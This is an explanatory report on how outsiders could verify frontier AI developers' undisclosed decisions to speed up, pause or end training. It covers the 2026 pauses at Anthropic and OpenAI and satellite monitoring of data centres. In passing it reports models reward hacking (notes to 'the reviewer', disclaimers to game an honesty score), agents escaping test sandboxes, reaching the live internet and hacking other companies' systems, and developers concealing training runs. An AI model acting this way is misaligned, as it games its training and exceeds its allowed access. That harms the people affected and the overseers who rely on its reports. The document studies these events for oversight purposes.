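# How outsiders can verify undisclosed decisions to speed up, pause or end frontier AI training

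## What counts as a training decision, and why it is hard to see

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies train them, and a state project could too. These frontier developers decide in private when to start training the next model, how many chips to give it, and whether to speed up, pause or end the training. Outsiders mostly learn of these decisions from the developer. Verification means finding out another way, or at least checking what the developer says. The outside party that does this is the verifier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) pairs the verifier with a "Prover", a developer that wants to show it has followed the rules, and assumes that the Prover will break them if it can still appear compliant.

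Regulators are the obvious verifiers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips checks the notice before providing access to them. A regulator running such a scheme also has to account for training runs that developers don't report.

Rivals have a different interest. Shavit points out that competing companies might all prefer to test more and rush less, but still not do it because none can see whether the others are being as careful. Few will slow down on trust, since even a short delay can use up much of a company's lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training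 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

Treaty partners would face the same problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research followed by a negotiated slowdown with China, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had in mind the US and China checking each other. Some of the demand comes from inside the companies. In July 2026, thezvi's blog post *AI #179 Part 1* reported that over 1,290 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Investors have a financial motive, because a delayed model can delay revenue. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that Anthropic's share prospectus listed a training delay among its risk factors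 five weeks before Amodei announced the delay to the wider public.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is a continuous job that adjusts the parameters on many chips at once, over days to months. The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Pretraining takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as maths or coding problems, each attempt receives a score, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers typically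 alternate this later training with tests until they are satisfied with the results, so when training ends can be a matter of judgement.

Inference is running a finished or partly trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer, without changing its parameters. RL also involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, call RL "inference-heavy" for this reason. This overlap makes it harder for a verifier to tell training from serving customers by monitoring the chips.

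Compute is the amount of calculation a job uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that maximum. At 35 per cent, a run of Grok 4's size would take about 17 million chip-days, or about five and a half months on 100,000 chips.

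The same chips can serve pretraining, RL and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives an estimate for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: at the end of 2025 it had the use of chips equal to about 1.74 million H100s, for research and customers together. A tenth of that fleet could do a run of Grok 4's size in a little over three months. (Not every chip is free to move. Where a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, the developer may have no power to turn those chips over to research.)

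Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models took about 10 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies are 23 per cent for MiniMax and 12 per cent for Z.ai. The rest went on other research work, such as experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. An outsider monitoring all of a company's chips would therefore see them busy whether or not a final training run was going ahead.

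### Intentions, decisions, activities and outcomes

A verifier might be looking for any of four things, and can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. An intention is what the developer's leaders mean to do, perhaps only under some condition. A decision is a commitment that changes what staff and chips will do. An activity is the use of chips to train a model. An outcome is what the training produces, such as a released model.

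An intention, a decision, a training run and a public release can each exist without the next, and Anthropic had examples of this in 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop building AI if its leaders came to believe that it could not be done safely. No decision to stop has followed from that intention. Anthropic also decided to start pretraining its next model in November, then moved the start to January, so the decision to train existed without the training. Nolan (2026) reported in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that in April Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos but had not released it to the public, judging it too dangerous.

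Outsiders also cannot reliably infer training decisions from a model's release or withdrawal. A new release need not mean a new large run, since developers often update a deployed model through further small rounds of training without repeating pretraining. A developer can also withdraw a model without stopping any training. For example, thezvi reported that OpenAI permanently deactivated an internal research model that had broken out of a test and hacked another company. That model already existed, so its deactivation does not show that OpenAI abandoned a training run.

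Most proposals for verifying AI focus on activities and their results. Shavit lists what a monitoring system could establish about a run: its total compute, its data, the share of training done by RL, and the finished model's test scores. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists chip numbers, locations, data, areas of use, and whether AI systems follow declared protocols. Neither list includes decisions. This is reasonable, because training leaves physical traces while a decision may leave only a changed date in a planning document, but a verifier who wants to know about the decision must either infer it from the activity or get access to the people and papers involved.

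### Three decisions and the events that resemble them

The decisions at issue are acceleration, pause and termination. All three have innocent doubles.

| Decision | Definition | Events that can look the same from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | A decision to train sooner, faster or at larger scale than the developer's earlier plan | A run that starts on its planned date; chips that arrive under an old contract; work that moves in from another site; a surge in customer use; a restart after a hardware fault |
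| Pause | A decision to stop or postpone training with the intention of resuming it | A run that ended on schedule; a hardware fault; a move to another site; a switch of chips to customers |
| Termination | A decision to end training before its planned completion, with no intention of resuming it | Everything that resembles a pause, and a pause itself |

Scheduled endings are the events most likely to be mistaken for a decision to stop training early, because every successful run has one. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer that started later could use better chips and methods. This gives outsiders only a rough upper limit on a run's planned length. A run whose visible activity stops after three months may be complete, and one that stops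 after eight may have been cut short. Outsiders also have more runs to track. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027.

Hardware faults are harder to quantify. Denain and Wu count failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs as ordinary features of research computing, and say that developers keep the hardware busy more consistently during final runs. If that is right, a long idle period in the middle of a final run is more informative to a verifier than one of the same length among experiments, but the verifier would first have to know which of the two it was observing.

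Moves between sites are easy to misread because the building and the developer are often separate businesses. Epoch AI reports that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer can spread its training over several clusters, so training that stops in one building may continue in another. Chips may also switch to customers' work. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents out part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. If xAI's training stopped at such a site, the reason might be a rental deal, and the chips might by then be training a competitor's model.

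A postponed start is harder for a verifier to detect than any of these, because nothing stops. The developer can keep running experiments or inference on the chips it had set aside for the training run.

### The plan that the verifier has not seen

Whether training is "faster" or "paused" depends on what the developer planned. Suppose a developer plans to start a run on day *s*₀ and use *C*₀ FLOP in total, at *r*₀ FLOP a day. The run actually starts on day *s* and uses *C* FLOP, at *r* FLOP a day. The developer has accelerated if it chose to make *s* earlier than *s*₀, *r* higher than *r*₀ or *C* larger than *C*₀. A verifier with very good instruments might estimate *s*, *r* and *C*, but no instrument will recover the planned values, which exist only in the developer's files and in the heads of its staff.

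Anthropic's delay is hard to verify even though the company has talked about it. Tech Trenches, a blog hostile to Anthropic, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. That objection is hard to fault. The blog also concedes that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. This is some evidence of a delay, but it rests on securities law rather than any measurement of training.

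A verifier who doesn't know a developer's plan can compare its training runs with the industry trend. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. But a developer whose new run matches the trend, using five times the compute of last year's, may have planned a threefold increase and sped up, or planned an eightfold increase and held back.

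Comparing a developer's pace with its own past pace is more useful, but it still doesn't show whether the developer decided to accelerate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. To make even this estimate, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, WPXI reports. The estimate also compares Anthropic's pace with the previous year's rather than with its plan, and a company that doubles its pace as planned has not made a decision to accelerate in the sense used here.

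A pause is hard to tell from a termination because the two differ only in what the developer intends to do next. On the day a run stops, both can leave the same saved parameters and the same chips free for other work. The developer's leaders may not know yet which it is. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay if safety progress was not good enough by January, which leaves the length open. Waiting helps the verifier a little, since a run that resumes was evidently not terminated, but a run that stays stopped is harder to classify. If better chips and methods make very long runs a poor use of money, they also reduce the value of a paused, half-finished model, so a pause that lasts most of a year could become a termination that nobody formally decided on.

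### Three levels of concealment

An undisclosed programme is a training effort whose existence, scale or timetable the developer has not revealed to the party trying to verify it. The definition covers situations that differ widely in how much the verifier already knows.

At the first level, a known developer hides a decision. Outsiders know the company, its main data centres and perhaps even the model in training, but not the decision or the plan behind it. Hiding these takes almost no effort, since the developer only has to keep quiet. More sensors would not necessarily help, because even a perfect record of what every chip did last month would not show the schedule the company had in mind the month before.

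At the second level, a known developer hides a whole run. The verifier knows that the chips exist but not how they are being used. Scher and Thiergart treat checking that known compute is not being used for a large training run as a separate goal, and they judge it difficult overall. Final runs use a low share of the developer's compute, so it can pass off a forbidden run as experiments or customer traffic. Shavit proposes having the developer account for the runs it did carry out, as part of proving that it did not carry out another. The same logic would apply to a pause, which is also a claim that something is not happening.

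The third level is a project that nobody outside knows exists, the case closest to a clandestine nuclear programme. A verifier would have to find the project before checking whether it had sped up or paused. This level is the hardest to hide, because the developer must obtain chips, electricity and staff without anyone noticing. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can now train one model together. They mention sites of 5,000 chips, and twenty of those would supply the 100,000 chips in the calculation above if the links between them did not slow training. But Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them.

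## The pauses of 2026 and when outsiders learned of them

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI revealed about ten decisions to undo, slow, postpone or stop work on their most capable models. Judging by the public record of these decisions, outsiders can't yet detect them on their own. Every account of a pause in training came from the company that had paused, and no outsider is known to have noticed one first.

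Most of the decisions followed a run of security failures in July. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real computer systems, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another. But Anthropic had made two of its decisions months earlier and had not published them.

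### Anthropic's decisions of February and April

In February, Anthropic's staff saw signs of reward hacking in the RL run for Mythos Preview, an early version of Claude Mythos. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing the task. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to game a score meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the tasks. The public learned of this on 31 August from Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

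A rollback can delay a run as much as a short pause, though it is neither a pause nor a termination. The chips repeated three days of work, so a verifier metering them would have seen a busy cluster throughout and would have needed the original schedule to notice the delay.

In April, Anthropic decided to freeze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. An RL environment consists of a task, the software it runs in and the rule for scoring it. By spring the company was making environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that developers want to keep honest so they can monitor it. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and put them back only once they were fixed. Anthropic does not claim to have stopped RL training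 itself, but the freeze may have delayed some runs because every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another run.

In the same month, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL, and stopped building most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. These changes could easily have slowed model development more than the rollback did, but Anthropic gives no estimate of their effect.

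Anthropic published its post six to seven months after the rollback and four to five months after the freeze began. These lags are approximate because the company gave only the months of the two events. Anthropic mentions no outside check on either decision. The independent review it was planning with METR concerned the summer's incidents.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

Outsiders learned of OpenAI's slowdown in stages. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told an audience at the Black Hat security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which is mainly about another subject, reports the remark near the end.

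OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Outsiders learned of the pause within a day, the shortest lag of the year. It probably helped that OpenAI had a published policy, the Preparedness Framework, on what to do at this threshold. An outsider who had seen the test results could have used that policy to predict the decision.

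A bigger disclosure came eleven days later, when OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had also paused some inference in its research clusters, where a model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, other research and work on customer products also continued.

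OpenAI gave no start date, but the two weeks were over by 18 August, so the pause must have begun by 4 August, at least two weeks before the public learned of it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts the start in July, which would make the lag at least 18 days. Either way, the RL pause had already begun when OpenAI published its post about Astra on 7 August, and the post did not mention it, which shows that a company can disclose one pause promptly without disclosing another.

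Some outsiders, including journalists, heard the news earlier than others, but they heard it from OpenAI. The company gave Axios the Astra news before publishing it, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it would delay the release. Axios' follow-up on 10 August, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, was based on the company's announcement and did not mention the two-week RL pause. OpenAI also briefed reporters before the announcement of 18 August.

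After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had brought in two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, which studied what the models had done. Neither OpenAI's posts nor the press coverage mentions anyone outside the company confirming that RL training had stopped for two weeks. Some critics would have discounted such a confirmation because of the financial and personal ties between evaluators and developers described in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026).

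### Anthropic's summer pause and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 14 August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to pause. Seventeen days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. After the July incidents it had stopped using higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models "for several weeks", and most of the RL had since resumed. It had also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly suspended its own.

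A pause that lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August was almost certainly under way on 14 August, or had only just ended. Both statements can be true if "pause" on 14 August meant halting work on a whole model. But anyone who relied on the first statement to infer what was happening inside Anthropic would have been wrong.

The companies made these choices while many of their employees were calling for a coordinated slowdown. In late July, the employees appealed to the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). They included Amodei, two of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours.

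Nolan reports that some people in the industry took the pauses to be a direct result of the letter. Outsiders cannot settle this for OpenAI. The company never published the date its RL pause began, so they cannot tell whether it came before or after the letter.

Anthropic's August post describes two kinds of pacing. Pacing within a company means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, while pacing across the field means coordination between government and industry, which Anthropic thinks should be "legible and verifiable". Companies chose all the pauses of 2026 themselves, and no company had committed to making its pauses verifiable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained to Nolan about this and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

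### How a partial pause turns into a full one

The headline of Nolan's Fortune article refers to "some AI training", but the text says Anthropic "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". That is much broader than Anthropic's claim, which was that it paused RL only in the higher-risk environments and did not pause pretraining. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* kept the narrower wording.

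Anthropic's statement that "the majority of RL has resumed" reads as if most of it had stopped, which doesn't fit easily with a pause of only the higher-risk environments. The company gives no figure for the share of RL affected, so an outsider can't tell whether RL on new models was slightly disrupted in August or almost stopped.

A verifier who relied on Fortune's version could wrongly accuse Anthropic of lying about its pause if the company's training chips turned out to be busy throughout August. The chips could have been running pretraining or lower-risk RL, which Anthropic had never claimed to stop. A developer could also exploit such loose wording by pausing a small part of its training and letting headlines describe it as a pause. To be checkable, a claim to have paused needs to specify the stage of training, the models, the kinds of task and the dates. None of the summer's announcements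 gave all four.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, not the live internet, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

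OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. The incident therefore led to both a termination and a pause, and the public could distinguish them only through OpenAI's statement.

The pause is usually said to have lasted 11 days. That figure comes from an OpenAI statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that the company resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, the day of the incident. The wider pause came later. Condon dates that decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites, though this may be when the company announced the decision rather than when it made it. If the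 Friday date is right, most of OpenAI's frontier training was paused for about six days, and only a single run was paused during the five days before that.

It is also unclear whether pretraining stopped. The words "with tool-use" might apply only to inference, or also to training and evaluation. If they apply to training, the pause may not have covered pretraining, which involves no tools. When it ended the pause, OpenAI announced the resumption of RL and internal inference. Condon's statement that OpenAI "halted development" of its models may well be too strong.

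The restart took longer to become public than the pause had. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed on 1 October. For 22 days, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have believed that its most capable models were still on hold. OpenAI had said in September that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, but it gave no date, and outsiders could not tell whether it had met that condition. METR and Redwood, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said publicly in October that they had not verified the company's fixes.

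OpenAI also decided that month to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a 28 September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. The model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This may be the only case that year in which a newspaper reported a decision before the company disclosed it, though shelving a release doesn't count as terminating training. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

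### The November delay and how much it delays

On 30 November, Amodei announced the postponement of Anthropic's next pretraining run. Anthropic hasn't published the date of the decision. The earlier mention in the share prospectus doesn't establish when it was made, because a risk factor can describe something that has happened or something that might happen.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose reaction to the essay was published by Lifland, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's minimum length of six weeks. The estimate can be this small because the delay holds up one pretraining run while Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. If final runs take as small a share of Anthropic's research compute as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, most of its research can continue through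 December, and the run that starts in January can use the results.

So a verifier could confirm the length of the delay to the day and still know very little about how much it slowed the company down. Judging that would require knowing what the researchers worked on and what the chips were used for during the delay.

The motive for a delay is even harder to verify. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, thezvi grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but adds that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. From outside, a training run delayed for safety would look the same as one delayed because the chips weren't ready. Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons, and the public has only the company's account.

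### One leak, and no known accelerations

In 2026, employees told the press about a conditional intention to slow down, not a decision. In the week of 8 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other companies. Several people familiar with the meeting described it to Bloomberg, whose story The Business Times ran as *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI paused less than three weeks later because an agent had reached the internet. Nobody at the meeting could have known that would happen, so a verifier who had treated the leak as advance notice of a pause would have been right by luck.

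No undisclosed acceleration is documented for 2026. The closest cases are OpenAI's restart in October, which the company did not disclose for three weeks, and Anthropic's admission in August that by spring it had been producing RL environments "at a more rapid pace than ever". Neither case shows a company speeding up beyond its own plan.

This is weak evidence that accelerations are rare, because companies have more reason to publicise a pause than a speed-up. Nolan describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to appear the most attuned to safety while both prepared to go public. Admitting to a speed-up would not help a company appear safer, and it would push competitors to hurry.

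The table shows the time between each decision and its disclosure, as closely as the published dates allow. It includes OpenAI's restart because anyone verifying a pause needs to know when it ended.

| Decision | Length or effect | When decided | When made public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rolls back part of the Mythos Preview RL run | Three days of training discarded | February | 31 August | Six to seven months |
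| Anthropic freezes changes to RL environments | About a month | April | 31 August | Four to five months |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Around the start of August | 31 August | About a month |
| OpenAI pauses RL on its latest models | Two weeks | By 4 August; in July according to Condon | 18 August | At least two weeks |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | Not published | 18 August | Unknown |
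| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Many workloads still paused on 18 August | 6 or 7 August | 7 August | A day at most |
| OpenAI ends the run that reached the internet | Permanent | 20 September or soon after | By 27 September | A week at most |
| OpenAI pauses other work on its most capable models | Until 1 October | Between 20 and 26 September | 25 or 26 September | Six days at most |
| OpenAI restarts that work | – | By 1 October | 23 October | About three weeks |
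| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No October release | Not published | 28 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks | Not published | 30 November; hinted at in the prospectus five weeks earlier | Unknown |

These lags can't be treated as typical, because the table can include only decisions that a company eventually revealed. It is least complete for recent months. Anthropic kept the February rollback private for at least 184 days, and a decision made after early June and kept private for that long would still have been secret at the start of December. All the cases also come from two companies that had chosen to discuss safety publicly. A developer that publishes less, or a state project, could have made the same decisions in the same months without appearing in the table.

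## What satellite images, spending and model releases reveal

The chips in a data center give off heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Developers also leave traces in their accounts, contracts, staffing and products. These traces are fairly good evidence that a developer is expanding, but poor evidence that it has stopped training for a few weeks.

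### From cooling fans to compute

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its map of large AI data centres, is probably the fullest public account of how to estimate a data centre's compute from overhead images. The researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and the images themselves. After learning that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. To tell a data centre from a warehouse, they look for rows of cooling units and backup generators, and for an electrical substation nearby.

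They then estimate the site's IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment can draw:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit with a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model relates capacity to the type of unit, the number and width of its fans, and its floor space. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

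The next step turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip

Here the power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server, the network and other equipment. The researchers seldom know which chips a site uses, so they infer the type from what the owner had bought by then, assuming chips go into service about three months after their sale. They multiply the number of chips by the rated speed of each to get the site's compute, which Epoch AI expresses as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

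Permits are better evidence of a company's building plans than satellite images, which better show what it has already built. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel and pollute the air. The permit lists the number and size of the generators. Companies often choose generators that can cover the site's peak load, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. But plans change, and some local governments don't put permits online.

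Epoch AI reports that manufacturers' specifications would allow a site's true cooling capacity to be between half and twice the model's estimate. Where the researchers had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of it. They expect 80 per cent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. These figures may make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same comparison data.

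Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside.

Many sites are also missing from the map. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage was only 15 per cent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, so it is improving quickly. Still, a developer that wanted to move a training run out of view could probably find an unmapped site.

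### Abilene, building by building

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how well this method can work. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site had eight working buildings with 824 MW of IT power and compute equal to about 1.02 million H100s, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Builders began clearing land in May 2024 and the first building was fully running in September 2025, so anyone watching had about 16 months' notice of the new capacity.

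The exact opening dates were harder to get right. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in a satellite image of 24 March 2026, although fewer cars stood beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI listed them as running from 1 April. On 22 April, however, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which meant that only the first two buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the researchers moved the date for buildings 3 and 4 to late May and, after reviewing buildings 7 and 8, moved the date for those from July to November. The November date is based on the assumption that building 8 would take the same seven months as building 3 to get from one visible stage to completion.

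The dates were wrong by two to four months at one of the best-documented sites in the world, and a company's statement prompted the correction. Errors are presumably larger for sites whose owners say nothing. Epoch AI also cut its estimate of the final capacity of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100 equivalents after information from an industry expert showed that some of the buildings were not for AI.

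The type of chip matters as much as the power. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but compute equal to only 81,000 H100s. Abilene gets about 2.6 times as much compute from each megawatt. Guessing the wrong chip could therefore distort an estimate of a site's compute more than miscounting its fans would.

Changes in construction are easy to misread as changes in training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took on an adjacent 900 MW site. Someone following only Abilene might have concluded that OpenAI was cutting back. Work on the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin stopped in January 2025, which delayed future chips but did not interrupt any already training a model.

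Images are more useful for catching companies that exaggerate their pace, because a building is hard to fake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations.

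### Heat seen from orbit

Epoch AI's method estimates a site's capacity by counting its fans, which are visible whether or not they are running, so a pause would not change the estimate. The Federation of American Scientists similarly concludes that ordinary satellite photographs show construction much better than operation, and that once a site is finished, the main visible sign of activity may be cars in the car park.

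Thermal cameras can reveal more. In December 2025, the British company SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, released one of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). At that resolution, an analyst can tell which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards are warm and which are dormant. A verifier could use such images to check whether a new building has started operating or part of a site has become inactive.

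The picture most likely dates from 2023, earlier than its release suggested, since SatVu's only satellite failed in December of that year (Pultarova, 2025, *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*). Its replacement, HotSat-2, was launched in March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that on 25 April the new satellite detected a Cuban oil refinery operating, two days before the government announced that it had restarted. SatVu also judged an Australian gas plant to be running at half capacity. If such estimates are reliable, thermal images can show roughly how much of its capacity a site is using, as well as whether it is running. However, these examples come from the company selling the images, and none of the sites is an AI data centre.

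The Rockdale site is in fact a bitcoin mine, which illustrates the limits of the technique rather well. A chip training a model, a chip answering customers and a machine mining bitcoin all turn electricity into heat. From orbit they are all just warm. (Finer measurements of a site's electricity use might separate some of these jobs, but a thermal image is a single snapshot.)

A data center may stay just as hot during a training pause, because the company can use the chips for other work. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its share prospectus as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its customers want more compute than it has, so it could use chips freed by a pause to serve them.

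Some pauses would leave chips idle. OpenAI stopped some RL and part of the inference in its research clusters in the summer of 2026, so it may have left chips unused, although smaller training runs continued. A verifier who saw a drop in power use would still have to rule out ordinary causes. Epoch AI puts the average power draw of large AI data centres at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If one of Abilene's eight buildings shut down, the site's load would fall by about an eighth, but maintenance could cause the same drop. Anthropic has also pledged to use less power when demand on the grid is highest, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports, and a reduction on a hot afternoon could look much like a pause.

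SatVu eventually wants enough satellites to pass over a site 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. Images that frequent could let a verifier date a shutdown to within hours, but the verifier still wouldn't know what had shut down.

### How much training fits into two weeks

Some arithmetic shows how much a short pause can matter. Take an imaginary site with 1 GW of IT power and chips that need 2 kilowatts each, including their share of the other equipment. It holds 500,000 chips. Suppose each can do 2×10¹⁵ FLOP a second and training achieves 35 per cent of that. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the site performs

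500,000 × 2×10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 3×10²⁵ FLOP a day.

It would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of the largest run Epoch AI knows of, in about 33 days. If every chip sat idle for two weeks, the developer would lose about 4×10²⁶ FLOP.

These inputs are illustrative but close to those of a real site. The table compares them with the Abilene site. Its builder, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

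| | Illustrative site | Abilene, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,000 MW | 824 MW |
| Chips | 500,000 | About 400,000 |
| Power per chip | 2 kW | About 2.1 kW |
| Peak speed per chip | 2×10¹⁵ FLOP a second | About 5×10¹⁵ a second |
| Training compute a day, at 35 per cent use | 3×10²⁵ FLOP | 6×10²⁵ FLOP |
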